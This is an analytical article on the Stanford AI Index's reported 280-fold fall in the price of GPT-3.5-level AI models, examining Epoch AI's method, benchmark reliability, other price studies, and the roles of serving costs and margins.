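# The 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level AI, 2022 to 2024

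## What the AI Index reported and how the figure was calculated

The price of using an AI model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold. The estimate comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, part of a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

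Language models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. A business that builds on someone else's model usually sends its text to the provider's programming interface (API) and pays a list price per million tokens. Many providers set one rate for input, the text the customer sends, and a higher rate for output, the text the model writes. Running a trained model to answer a query is called inference, and its cost is separate from the earlier cost of training the model. The AI Index figure concerns list prices, not what providers spend on inference.

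GPT-3.5 is the family of OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at its launch on 30 November 2022. Stanford HAI used a test called MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) to decide which later models were as good. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, which has about 15,000 questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, computer science and law. The questions mostly test high-school and college knowledge, with some reasoning. Each has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%.

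### How Epoch AI built the series

Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI, calculated the price trend with Stanford HAI and published the underlying table. Most of the prices come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. The early OpenAI prices, including the $20 figure, come from Epoch's own records.

Input and output rates first have to become one number. Epoch used a blended price that counts input three times and output once:

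blended price = (3 × input price + output price) ÷ 4

When a developer sells access to its own model, Epoch used the developer's rates. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, so anyone with the hardware can download and run them, and several companies sell access to them. For those models, Epoch used the median price across the companies. It recorded each later price change as a new observation with its own date. If the rate depended on prompt length, Epoch used the rate for the shortest prompts. It left out reasoning models, which work through problems at length in text before they answer and so cost more to use than their price per token suggests.

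The last step is a threshold method, which tracks the lowest price of any model at or above a fixed score. Epoch set the threshold at 64.8% on MMLU, its score for GPT-3.5. It then went through the models in order of release and kept each one that met the threshold at a lower price than every earlier model that had met it, which left seven entries.

| Date | Model | Developer | Blended price per million tokens | MMLU score |
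|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | $20.00 | 64.8 |
| 6 March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | $2.00 | 68.0 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (new version) | OpenAI | $0.75 | 68.0 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | $0.50 | 71.0 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | $0.13 | 79.0 |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | $0.10 | 71.0 |
| 3 October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | Google | $0.07 | 75.0 |

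The $20 entry combines ChatGPT's launch date with the price of a related model. ChatGPT's own model had no price per token at launch, because developers could not reach it through an API until 1 March 2023 (The Decoder, 2023). That day OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo at $0.002 per thousand tokens, a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI*, a note on his blog, identified the model at the old price as text-davinci-003. The substitution seems fair, since OpenAI wrote that early testers had moved from text-davinci-003 to Turbo with only small changes to their prompts. The $20 price was not a launch premium either, since Epoch AI lists the older and weaker GPT-3 at the same price from September 2022.

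The $0.13 entry for Gemini 1.5 Flash has the wrong date. Google did not cut the model's price to $0.075 for input and $0.30 for output, a blended price of $0.13, until 12 August 2024, according to its announcement, *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more*. Input had cost $0.35 until then, according to Willison (2024), in *8th August 2024*, and Google's stated 71% cut in the output price implies that output had cost about $1.03. The blended price in May was therefore about $0.52, slightly above Claude 3 Haiku's. By August Llama 3.1 8B already cost $0.10, so Gemini 1.5 Flash was never the cheapest qualifying model. Without it, the $0.13 step moves about six weeks later, to 24 June, and belongs to Gemma 2 9B, another Google model in Epoch AI's data. The first and last points in the series do not change.

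### Recomputing the fall

Dividing $20 by $0.07 gives 286, which agrees with "more than 280-fold". But $0.07 is a rounded price, and rounding a price this small noticeably changes the result. *Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B is now production ready* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) lists Google's rates as $0.0375 for input and $0.15 for output. The blended price is $0.0656, which makes the fall 305-fold.

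The weighting of input and output prices affects the result more than rounding does. OpenAI charged the same rate for input and output at the start of the series, while Google charged four times as much for output as for input at the end. The price therefore fell nearly 533-fold for a customer who submits long documents and wants one-word answers, but closer to 133-fold for one who types a line and gets pages back.

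Stanford HAI's real mistake is in the dates. Stanford HAI gave the period as "approximately 1.5 years" in the body of the report and as 18 months in the chapter's highlights, and the 18 months recur in Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025), a summary for general readers. From 30 November 2022 to 3 October 2024 is 22 months. The slip does no harm to the total, but it distorts any yearly rate that a reader derives from it:

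yearly factor = (starting price ÷ final price)^(1 ÷ years)

The formula gives a 43-fold annual fall in price over 1.5 years, but the true interval was 1.84 years, which gives about 21-fold. The 1.5-year figure may come from counting from the wrong row of the table, since GPT-3.5 Turbo came 19 months before Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. However, the starting price in that row is $2, which is too low to give a 280-fold fall.

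The price fell unevenly. The first tenfold drop took about three months and came from one company, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo. Over the 19 months from March 2023, the price fell 29-fold, from $2 to $0.07, or about 8-fold a year. The $2 price is probably the better starting point for measuring how fast competition and better models were cutting prices by 2024.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price against date, using all seven observations rather than only the first and last. The fitted price falls from $10.01, half the actual starting price, to $0.06, a rate of about 16-fold a year. Moving the $0.13 step to June 2024 lowers the rate to about 15-fold. Epoch repeated the calculation with the threshold at 68.0, the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo. This removes only the $20 observation from 2022, and the fitted rate drops to about 9-fold a year.

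### The GPQA example and the range of 9 to 900

Stanford HAI gave a second example using GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions that is much harder than MMLU. It reported that the price of models scoring above 50% fell from $15 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 for Microsoft's Phi 4 in December 2024.

The AI Index combines the $15 price of one model with the May 2024 release date of another. In Epoch AI's table, $15 is the price of GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from November 2023 and scored exactly 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 53% and was priced at $7.50. The price fell 125-fold in the 13 months after GPT-4 Turbo, or roughly 80-fold a year, and 63-fold in the seven months after GPT-4o. The AI Index's figure of 125-fold in seven months would amount to well over 3,000-fold a year.

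Stanford HAI also cited Epoch AI's finding that prices have fallen "anywhere from 9 to 900 times per year", depending on the task. Epoch got that range by applying the threshold method to six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA), two sets of mathematics problems, the coding test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Whenever a new model beat all earlier ones on a benchmark, its score became another threshold. Epoch fitted a line to the prices for each threshold where at least four models had successively lowered the price. The median rate was 50-fold a year, so the 16-fold yearly fall for GPT-3.5-level performance on MMLU is one of the slower cases.

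Much of the spread in these rates comes from the period that each trend line covers. The steepest line, for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on only four prices: $7.50 in May 2024, $6.00 in June, $2.19 in September and $0.12 in December. That is a 63-fold fall in seven months. The rate of about 900-fold a year extrapolates this trend to a full year, over which no such fall has been observed, and depends mostly on the last price drop, to Phi 4.

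Short data series can produce extreme trends by chance, but Epoch AI found some evidence of a real acceleration. All of the fastest trends began after January 2024. When Epoch excluded data from before that month, the median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, and prices fell faster even for performance levels that models had first reached earlier. Epoch was unsure whether the fastest declines would persist.

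### How well MMLU captures "GPT-3.5 level"

Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B scored 75, about ten points above the 64.8 mark. The threshold method ignores the extra points, but a buyer in October 2024 got a better model by this test as well as a lower price. The model closest to 64.8 in Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, was no cheaper. It came out in September 2024, just missed the mark with 64.0, and cost $0.08.

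The 64.8 mark is less certain than its decimal place suggests. Epoch filled gaps in Artificial Analysis's scores from Papers with Code or developers' own reports, and its table does not show which source supplied 64.8. Other scores for the same model are close. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) lists text-davinci-003 at 64.6, a number taken from earlier papers, and *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 63.7 from running OpenAI's models through one common set-up. Scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo vary more. *GPT-Fathom* reports between 61.9 and 69.6 depending on the version, and JosephusCheung's forum post *MMLU of ChatGPT/GPT3.5-turbo is 69~70, GSM8K 78.2* collects values of 69.1 and 70.

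These differences don't affect the final price, since Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B clears every proposed mark, but they greatly change the starting price. With the mark at 64.8, the series starts at $20 and falls 286-fold. At 68.0, it starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 and falls 29-fold. At 70, it starts with GPT-4, the first model in Epoch's table to reach that mark, at $37.50 in March 2023 and falls 536-fold. Because all three marks could count as "GPT-3.5 level", the ratio is a poor summary, and the October 2024 price of about seven cents is the more reliable part of the finding.

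The intermediate steps are also open to doubt. Zheng and colleagues measured the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 61.9, the lowest score in their comparison, while Epoch entered it at 68.0. With the lower score, the $0.75 step would not qualify.

Disagreement of this size is normal for MMLU. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) gave 25 models the same test under near-identical conditions and compared the results with the scores that developers had reported. Most were close, but some differed by as much as five points. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 scored 73.5 against a reported 78.5, and GPT-4 scored 82.4 against a reported 86.4. Part of the disagreement comes from how a model is prompted. Google reported 90.04% for its Gemini Ultra with an elaborate prompting technique, but 83.7% with the usual method of showing five worked examples. A five-point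 drop would push GPT-3.5 Turbo below the threshold of 64.8 but would not disqualify any 2024 model in the series.

Some of the questions are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 5,700 of them, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all the test's questions contain errors. The experts found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, often because the official answer was incorrect. Such errors can change the ranking of top models with similar scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first on virology when only the sound questions were counted. The errors matter less when comparing scores of 64.8 and 75, because the gap is wide and every model is tested on the same faulty questions.

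Leakage of test questions into training data is a more serious worry, because it would favour newer models. MMLU's questions are on the internet, where developers gather training text, so a model may have seen the answers. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic some models did as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better. A model that agrees with a wrong official answer may have memorised it. Epoch AI adds that since 2024 developers seem to have made more use of their knowledge of benchmarks in training. We can't tell from either finding how much Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's score was inflated. Leakage would have to account for ten of its points to bring it below the GPT-3.5 level. That seems a lot, but this evidence doesn't rule it out.

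Chatbot Arena offers a partial check, since its users ask their own questions and there is no answer key to memorise. When the threshold is set at GPT-3.5 Turbo's Arena rating of 1106, Epoch AI's series again runs from $2 in March 2023 to $0.07 in October 2024, and the fitted rate is close to the one for an MMLU score of 68.0. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, at the end of the period, was rated 1211, above the original GPT-4 at 1186. The low price is therefore hard to dismiss as an artefact of one exam. However, the check covers only the 29-fold fall from $2, because Epoch has no Arena series for the $20 model. It also uses the same price data, and Arena users vote for answers they like, which may not be correct.

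The price was higher for other abilities. In October 2024, the cheapest model that Epoch AI lists as matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's 71% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, was Mistral NeMo at $0.13, about twice the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. Epoch does not list Flash-8B as reaching that score, either because it fell short or because Epoch had no result for it. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, announcing Flash-8B for Google, recommended it for "simple, higher volume tasks".

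## What other measurements of AI prices have found

The AI Index figure tracks the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Other researchers have measured the cost of completing a test, the price of a given quality across the whole market, or the price of the same model over time. Their estimates of how much prices fall each year range from about 7% to 75-fold. The cost of using the best model has risen.

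In an early estimate, published in November 2024, Guido Appenzeller wrote for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the price of a model of equal performance was falling about tenfold a year, a trend he called "LLMflation". The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in optimism about them, but Epoch AI's table shows a similar rate over a similar period. The price of matching GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9 fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, between 10- and 11-fold a year.

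### From price per token to cost per task

A customer's bill depends on the number of tokens as well as their price:

cost per task = price per token × tokens used

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, so the answer costs one cent. A newer reasoning model costs $5 per million tokens but uses 8,000 tokens on the same question. The price per token has halved, but the answer costs four cents, four times as much.

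Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, based their estimates on the price of running a whole benchmark. They took the lowest available price for each model from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis's website, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. They did this for GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a test of fixing real software bugs) and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition.

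A regression then separated the effect of time from the effect of quality:

log(benchmark price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × years

The coefficient c is the yearly change in log price for models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond it is about −1.67, or a 5.3-fold fall in price each year. The logit, log(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

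For their main results, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who cares only about those two things would not choose it. The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals for the main results.

| Benchmark | Good-value models | All models | Good-value open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
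| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6 | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The coding result is very uncertain, since it comes from 13 observations and its interval includes a rise in price.

Prices fell much faster for stronger models. When the researchers grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. GPT-4 scored 33% on this test in Epoch AI's data, so models at the GPT-3.5 level belong near the bottom. By this measure, the price of GPT-3.5-level performance was falling slowly in the period when the AI Index series ended.

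### How much of the fall came from better algorithms

Prices can fall because sellers accept smaller profits, and Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to screen out this effect. Rival companies can sell the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The good-value open-weight models became about 4.6 times cheaper a year on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. After dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed the remaining fall, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

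The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. Their source is *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, by Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, and a 30% improvement in performance per dollar lowers the cost by only 23%. With that correction, the algorithmic share is about 3.5-fold.

The choice of models matters far more. Across all open-weight models, including those that were poor value, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval includes a rise. After the hardware adjustment, no decline remains to attribute to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers design many models for speed or for other abilities, which this regression does not account for. That is plausible, but it means the 3-fold estimate describes progress only among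 the best-value open-weight models. The 3-fold estimate also assumes that companies hosting open-weight models earned similar margins throughout. If competition reduced those margins too, the estimate counts some of that reduction as technical progress.

### Why bills rose while prices fell

Although the price of reaching any given score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the average total cost of running a benchmark rose for GPQA Diamond and stayed roughly flat for SWE-bench Verified, where some models cost thousands of dollars to test. Newer models were often larger and produced longer reasoning. The cost of running the benchmarks on the best-scoring model at each date rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

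Some of the progress in scores also came from higher spending. Among good-value models, the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond was 1.30 on the logit scale, but only 0.68 when the regression held the cost of running the test fixed, so about half of the improvement was associated with more expensive runs. The gain fell less on AIME, from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.1 to 0.89.

A buyer who always wants the best model may therefore pay more each year, while one who needs only last year's performance pays much less. The AI Index figure applies to the second buyer. Growing token use should not distort this figure much, because Epoch AI left reasoning models out of the series. Epoch AI also compared six trends in evaluation cost with the matching trends in token price and found that the two fell at similar rates. The largest gap was for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, where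 the evaluation cost fell 200-fold a year and the token price 400-fold.

That check covers data only up to early 2025, and reasoning models have since become common. But the number of tokens needed for a fixed level of performance can fall among reasoning models too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27%, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The total cost fell roughly threefold even though each token cost nearly three times as much, the reverse of the worked example above.

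The comparison involves one benchmark and two models, with o4-mini set to high reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 to low. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) provides broader evidence from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. By its estimate, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate uses the cheapest way to reach each score, whatever the model or amount of reasoning, so it already accounts for changes in token use.

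The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of achieving a score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. In one example, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up, which would also fit the 31-fold and 1.7-fold groups in Gundlach and colleagues' data.

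### Price indices for the whole market

Statistical agencies usually want to know how prices change across a whole market, not only among its cheapest products. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a market-wide price index for text and code models from 21,024 posted prices, covering 3,208 models and 86 providers. The main results run from January 2025 to July 2026.

Zhu measured the change in prices in two ways. A matched-model index, which follows each model's own price from month to month, fell about 7% a year (0.07 in logs). A hedonic index uses a regression to compare models of equal quality, including new ones. It fell about 40% (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

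Matched-model and hedonic indexes differ because AI companies mostly offer better value by releasing new models, not by cutting the prices of old ones. If a company sells a model for $1 per million tokens and then releases a much better one at the same price, a matched-model index stays flat because neither model's price has changed, but a hedonic index falls because $1 now buys more capability. Something close to this happened in Zhu's data. The average posted price rose slightly, by 0.07 log points a year, and the whole quality-adjusted fall came from the greater capability of the models on sale.

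The fall was also uneven, with half of it coming in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the hedonic index did not fall, although the interval for those months includes both a moderate fall and a moderate rise.

These price estimates all depend on how quality is measured. Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability scale, using ten of the benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Zhu could test nine of those ten, and six seemed to work differently for models released in different years. Leaked test questions would produce this pattern, but other differences between generations of models could too.

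Removing the six suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated annual fall in log price shrank from 0.51 to 0.34, and its uncertainty interval then included zero. Under an alternative method that treats the capability estimates as exact, the estimated fall shrank from 0.89 to 0.38.

A hedonic index depends on how far apart the models are in capability as well as their order, so a stable ranking does not protect the result. The regression estimates how much more sellers charge for each extra unit of capability and uses that premium to value improvements over time. Without the suspect benchmarks, the models on sale still improved by about as much, but under the alternative method the premium for each unit was roughly half as large, so the same progress was valued at less money. Under Zhu's main method, the slowdown is too uncertain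 to establish, so contamination remains a reason for caution but not a proven source of error.

Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted cost of a completed task fell. Three versions of the estimate differ even in direction, and all their intervals include zero. The data are weak because Artificial Analysis counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. Zhu withdrew a per-task result from the first version of the paper for this reason. The index also includes only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so it does not contradict the 13-fold estimate.

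Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models by price instead of quality. Input prices halved about every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years in the middle group, while the most expensive models showed no clear trend. The fits are weak even for the two cheaper groups. Sorting by price also misses the largest savings, which come when a buyer switches from an expensive model to an equally good one in a cheaper group.

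### The price of GPT-3.5-level performance since 2024

None of these studies continues the AI Index series at the 64.8 mark. Epoch AI's table ends in February 2025, and its last four months include no qualifying model cheaper than Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. Microsoft's Phi 4 came out in December 2024 at $0.12 per million tokens, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash followed in February at $0.18. Both were considerably better than Flash-8B, but switching to either would not have saved money for someone who needed only GPT-3.5-level performance.

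In March 2026, Du found still cheaper models from the company Liquid on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, with input prices as low as $0.01 per million tokens. Du gives no MMLU scores for them, so they can't simply be added to the series. A very small model might well score below GPT-3.5's level, as Llama 3.2 3B narrowly did in 2024.

Buyers may also pay more later than the October 2024 price of seven cents. The series records only new lows, so it would stay at seven cents even if Google withdrew the model. Gundlach and colleagues saw the prices of some older models rise when their cheapest hosts stopped offering them, but left those increases out of their analysis. Seven cents is therefore the lowest price recorded by October 2024 and may not be the price in late 2026.

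### Why the estimates differ

The main results measure quite different things:

| Source | What the price covers | Period | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model at GPT-3.5's MMLU score | November 2022 to October 2024 | 16-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold fall |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold fall |
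| Zhu | Tokens at a given capability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% fall |
| Zhu | Tokens from the same models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark on the best model available | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3- to 18-fold rise |

The studies cover different periods, which explains part of the gap. Epoch AI's series starts with the tenfold price drop of early 2023, before the data of Gundlach and colleagues or Zhu begin. Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are lower than Epoch's range of 9 to 900 times a year partly for this reason, and partly because they used a larger sample and measured the cost of running whole benchmarks. Epoch AI has also become more cautious about that range. A note in its 2026 article describes the earlier price trends as poor evidence for reasoning models and probably unusually vulnerable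 to contamination, and the article gives a very rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year.

The performance level a study tracks affects the result at least as much. A study that tracks recently achieved scores will find a faster fall than one that follows an old standard such as GPT-3.5. The decline within a single series can also slow as its threshold ages, even if the wider market hasn't changed.

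Counting only the cheapest models raises the estimates further. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, prices on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year for good-value models and 3.8-fold for all models. Zhu's index weights every listing equally, whether or not anyone uses it, which may understate the savings of buyers who switch. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a simpler version of the index fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and about 21-fold when weighted by use. That sample comes from one marketplace, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect elsewhere.

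Still, the focus on cheap models can't explain the whole difference. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability, a method close to Epoch AI's. That price fell only 1.6-fold a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3-fold for models above the cutoff for that month's top quarter. Part of the remaining gap may come from the tests used. A small, cheap model can match a larger one more easily on a single exam than on a scale built from dozens of benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, a threshold on one exam such as MMLU will overstate how quickly general ability becomes cheaper.

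## Whether a lower price means a lower cost of running a model

Stanford HAI presents the 280-fold fall as a fall in "inference costs", although it measured list prices. What the provider spends on chips, power and operations to answer a query is the serving cost, and a margin separates it from the price:

price = serving cost + margin

A falling price may mean that the model costs less to run, that the provider is making less profit, or that it is selling at a growing loss. Lower running costs tend to last, but a provider can stop selling at a loss at any time.

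Serving cost depends on what the chips cost to run and how much text they produce:

serving cost per token = cost of the chips per hour ÷ tokens produced per hour

### Cheaper chips

Stanford HAI also reports that hardware costs for a given level of performance fall 30% a year. Over the 1.84 years of the series, they would fall to 0.7^1.84, or 52%, of their original level, a 1.9-fold fall. Other causes must then account for the remaining factor of about 148. The 30% may instead be a yearly gain in performance per dollar, as in Robi Rahman's estimate for Epoch AI. In that case, hardware costs fell only 1.6-fold and the remaining factor is about 176.

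### Smaller models

A model's parameters are the numbers set during training. In a standard design, the chips perform roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, and they must fetch all the parameters from memory. A model a tenth the size takes about a tenth of the work and fits on fewer chips.

According to Stanford HAI, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed the same threshold with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction. This is close to the missing factor of 148 only by coincidence. Neither model appears in the price series, and PaLM was probably much larger than the model behind the $20 price.

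GPT-3 is a better starting point for comparing model sizes because Stanford HAI describes it as one of the models underpinning the original ChatGPT. It has 175 billion parameters. The two cheapest models in the series, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, have about 8 billion, as their names indicate. If GPT-3.5 was the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI has not confirmed, the parameter count fell about 22-fold.

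Price doesn't fall quite as fast as size. In Epoch AI's data for July 2024, the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters cost $0.10 per million tokens, the one with 70 billion cost $0.72 and the one with 405 billion cost $3.50. The largest version was 51 times the size of the smallest but cost 35 times as much. At that rate, a 22-fold reduction in size would lower the price about 16-fold. Smaller models would then explain more of the 286-fold fall than anything else, leaving a factor of roughly 7 to 11 for software, fuller use of chips and margins.

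This estimate is rough, and a lower one is defensible. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 3-fold yearly fall to better algorithms in a later period. At that rate, the fall over 22 months would be only 7.5-fold.

Small models improved partly because developers trained them on more data. Stanford HAI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 374 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion, 40 times as many. Training a small model far past the usual point of diminishing returns is expensive, but each query then costs less than it would on a larger model of similar ability. Part of the fall in serving cost therefore comes from spending more on training to save on inference.

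### Better software and busier chips

Software can get more tokens from the same chip. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes several methods. Engineers rewrite kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic, so that chips spend less time waiting for data. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once, which is quicker than generating them one by one. Caching stores the work already done on a prompt, so the model doesn't have to process the same text again.

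Providers also save money by keeping chips busy. A chip costs about the same per hour whether it is working or idle, so raising its use from 20% to 60% of capacity cuts the cost of each token by about two-thirds. A busy provider can also process many customers' requests together, fetching the parameters from memory once for the whole group.

Prices of older open-weight models show the combined effect of these changes, because the models stayed the same size. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the price of Llama 2 13B in Epoch AI's data fell from $0.35 to $0.22, and that of Llama 2 7B from $0.20 to $0.13. Both prices fell by more than a third, while cheaper hardware would have accounted for a drop of about 12%. Thinner margins and changes in which companies offered the models could also have contributed.

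### Evidence on margins from 2022 to 2024

The best evidence that price followed cost comes from the first price cut in the series. In March 2023, OpenAI introduced GPT-3.5 Turbo at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003. It said that "system-wide optimizations" had cut the cost of ChatGPT by 90% since December and that it was passing the savings on. If so, the whole price cut reflected lower running costs. But this is OpenAI's own account, and the 90% figure measures the fall in ChatGPT's cost since December rather than the difference in cost between GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003.

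No such statement exists for the remaining 29-fold fall. Epoch AI named smaller models and more cost-effective hardware as well-known causes of falling prices, but did not model the causes. It said that lower profit margins might explain some of the decline, but that it had found no clear evidence of this. The lack of evidence does little to rule out shrinking margins, because they would be hard to see from outside when providers rarely publish what a model costs to run.

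a16z, as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz is known, thought that margins had shrunk. It argued that open models from Meta, Mistral and others let low-cost hosts compete, which reduced profits and lowered prices.

Arithmetic limits how much margins can explain. If the gross margin is the share of the price left after serving costs, then:

price = serving cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A provider that cut its margin from 80% to zero would lower its price fivefold even if its cost per token stayed the same. To lower its price 148-fold this way, it would have to start with a margin above 99%. Lower margins could still account for much of the remaining factor of 7 to 11.

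Other companies' prices are good evidence that most of the fall in price was a real fall in cost. Several companies with no stake in Gemini sold Llama 3.1 8B for around ten cents. The median was $0.10, only about one and a half times Google's price for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. Google may have sold its model far below cost, which it could afford to do, and some of the other companies may also have been losing money to win customers.

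### The price cuts of 2026

Prices of some leading models fell abruptly in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the main changes. Prices in the table are per million input tokens and per million output tokens.

| Date | Model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, for three months | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
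| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, compared with GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, compared with Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |

The cut to GPT-5.6 Luna is the most revealing because it applies to a single model, whose price fell 80% about a month after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to efficiency gains. Better kernels had lowered serving costs by 20%, and improvements to speculative decoding had raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

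Those gains are too small to explain an 80% price cut. If both applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, they would reduce its serving cost by about 30%. OpenAI also says that better load balancing, which spreads requests across chips, produced a dramatic saving, but it gives no figure.

The price cuts across the GPT-5.6 family also suggest that efficiency was not the only reason for them. On the same day, OpenAI cut the price of the mid-range Terra by 20% and left the price of Sol, the most powerful version, unchanged, although the 20% saving from better kernels appears to refer to Sol. Luna's price fell overnight from a fifth of Sol's to a twenty-fifth, and the relative cost of running the two models is unlikely to have changed that quickly.

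Competition is the obvious alternative explanation. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports growing pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Woolf points out that Luna at its original price would have compared badly with one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. OpenAI may have launched Luna with a large margin and then given most of it up, or it may now sell Luna at a loss. We can't tell which without knowing what Luna costs to run, but efficiency alone seems unlikely to explain the price cut.

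Anthropic said it cut its own price because Opus 5.5 needs less compute to serve than Opus 5. Woolf thinks the two companies are responding to each other, and they did announce new models at lower prices on the same day in September. Both explanations can be true, since lower costs make it easier for a company to cut prices in response to a rival.

### Company losses and the cost of a query

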